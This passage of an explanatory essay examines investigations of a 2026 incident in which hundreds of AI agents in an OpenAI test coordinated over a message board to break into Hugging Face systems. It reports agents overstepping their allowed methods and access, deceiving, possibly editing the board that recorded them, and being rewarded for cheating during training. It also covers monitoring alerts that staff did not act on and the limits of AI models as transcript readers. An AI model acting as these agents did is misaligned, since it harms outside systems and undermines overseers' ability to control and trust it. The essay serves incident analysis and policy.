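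An investigator can limit the damage from a false record by finding a second record of the same event. METR compared messages on the board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. Anyone who dismisses an event that appears in both places has to assume that both records are false. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were investigating the same incident partly because they had separately found the same credentials.

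A second record helps most if the agents could not have altered it, and the message board did not fully meet that condition. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents gained permissions that probably made it possible for them to edit it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have made any important change but can't rule it out. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

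### When an AI model reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far too much for three people to read in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages.

They made mistakes that took some time to discover. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's deception without making clear that the behaviour was malicious. METR saw no specific evidence that the model had lied but could not rule it out.

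In a formal model, the AI reader, R, is a component between the log and the observations. Suppose R reads the two bank entries and reports 100 and 120. Then {R} is a diagnosis by itself, because if R is abnormal, the investigator has no reliable evidence that anybody was underpaid. R supplies every observation, so a single bias in R could distort them all in the same direction, as the dust storm did with the rain gauges.

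If an AI reader is biased, having the same model read everything again would not remove the bias. A person can check two bank entries in a minute but would have to sample from a thousand transcripts. METR's investigators read many passages themselves, but their analysis agents had usually selected those passages. A random sample would have given a better estimate of how often the AI reader was wrong, and a model from another developer might have made different mistakes.

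### Hundreds of agents and no way to rerun the events

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They shared discoveries and gave one another assignments, so investigators can't explain the outcome from a single agent's log.

The but-for test works badly here because other agents could have replaced almost any single agent. Suppose any ten of the 700 agents could have done the same damage. The outcome would depend on a particular agent only if 690 others dropped out, so each agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/691 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. Even the agent that started the main message board might not pass the test, since other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier.

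The attack may still have had an important cause despite these low scores. The scores are a reason to look for something the agents shared, such as their training or the way OpenAI set up the test.

Investigators would normally test such a cause by replay, but this incident involved tens of thousands of test runs and another company's live systems. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the research model that powered about 95% of the attacking agents, so investigators could not repeat even one of its decisions.

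As a substitute, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model tries to break into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. When the model ran with the surrounding software and system prompt from OpenAI's released products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the setup matters, but OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. The experiments also changed the software and the prompt together, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

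### When the cause is not a step

OpenAI's report gives reasons to look at training, permissions and oversight rather than at each attacking agent's first wrong action. An investigator who searched the transcripts for those actions would find hundreds, and correcting any one of them would probably have changed little.

During training, some agents received rewards after cheating or using parts of their environment that they should have left alone. OpenAI found that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. In the test, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart all relied on one internal service, through which they could reach one another and the internet.

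Staff also had warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, staff found that agents had taken control of the internal service. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

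An analyst can add training, permissions and oversight to the list of components, but none of them can appear in a minimal diagnosis without a rule for healthy behaviour. OpenAI has since written such a rule for responding to alerts. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, it expects them to pause the activity. An analyst could write this as:

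severe alert ∧ ¬shown false within 30 minutes ∧ ¬AB(response) → activity paused

This rule would let a diagnosis engine list the response as a possible fault if the activity continued. An analyst looking back at June without the rule would have to invent a standard that the staff did not have at the time.

The rule also applies to OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert can prevent an attack only if somebody acts on it, and the alert in June did not stop the test. Preventing the attack may therefore have required both better monitoring and a duty to pause.

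Training is harder to describe in a rule. A rule such as "a properly trained agent stays within its task" would make training a possible cause of almost any misbehaviour, so a diagnosis that named training would explain very little. OpenAI's measurements are more specific because they track particular behaviours over time. A direct test would be to train the same model without rewarding those behaviours and see whether its agents still attacked other systems, but this would cost far more than replaying a payroll run.

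Ezell and colleagues' framework covers training and, through its contextual factors, an agent's excessive access to tools. But it has no obvious category for staff who see a warning and let a test continue. The aviation system they cite, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influences. An analyst using the framework for this incident would need to add something similar.

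### Limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. METR therefore could not have concluded that oversight was the main cause.

In late July, METR called for deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, including into what had motivated the agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

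Critics argue that an investigation on these terms should not count as independent. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the records, could remove non-public information from the report, and can decide whether to invite outsiders again. Critics also object that a model involved in the attack did most of the reading.

METR acknowledges much of this but stands by its findings. It accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. It also says it was aware that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting decisions.

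OpenAI provided more than it had first offered. It invited the investigators back twice and eventually supplied most of the missing transcripts. The investigators' first draft had said they could not reach confident conclusions.

OpenAI's own report is also incomplete because it omits the exact prompt that researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR summarises the instructions, which told agents to use only a specified method. But outsiders need the exact wording to judge whether it contributed to the incident, and prompts are near the top of Ezell and colleagues' list of useful records.

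### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules on serious incidents. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

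A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with Article 55, requires a causal analysis, although the article itself does not. Ezell and colleagues note that the Code's third draft required the chain of events that led to the incident and a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and the factors behind them. The final version, published in July 2025, kept both requirements.

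Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, usually within 15 days of learning of the incident. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps preserve the chance of replaying the failure. The original start date was August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Whether Article 73 binds a provider in December 2026 therefore depends on the revised dates for its type of system.

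It is unclear how far either article applies to the July incident, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that powered most of the agents. The rules also don't specify how to investigate an incident. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues observed that the EU had not described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. A company could submit a written narrative without listing the explanations it considered or saying why it rejected them.

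### Cause, blame and liability

Finding what caused a failure does not determine who deserves blame. The unsolvable tasks helped cause the July attack, but the benchmark's creators had included them unintentionally, because it is hard to tell in advance whether such a task has a solution. The decision not to stop the test in June may also have been a cause. Whether the staff deserve blame for it depends on what they knew, what they should have known and what their instructions were. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame directly covers only what they knew.

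A diagnosis does not by itself determine who is legally liable. The employer in the payroll example owes worker A the missing 20 whether the fault was in S1, T1 or the timesheet. The diagnosis helps prevent the next underpayment and may help decide whether the employer can recover the money from a software supplier. In other cases, a court may ask whether a company took reasonable care, which depends on its duties as well as on what its agents did. An AI agent is not a legal person, so any liability falls on people or organisations even when the agent's action was the immediate cause.

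Under international aviation rules, accident investigations exist to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. There is a practical reason to investigate AI agents' failures the same way. Ezell and colleagues warn that companies unsure of their liability may avoid keeping or sharing detailed records, which investigators need to establish the cause.
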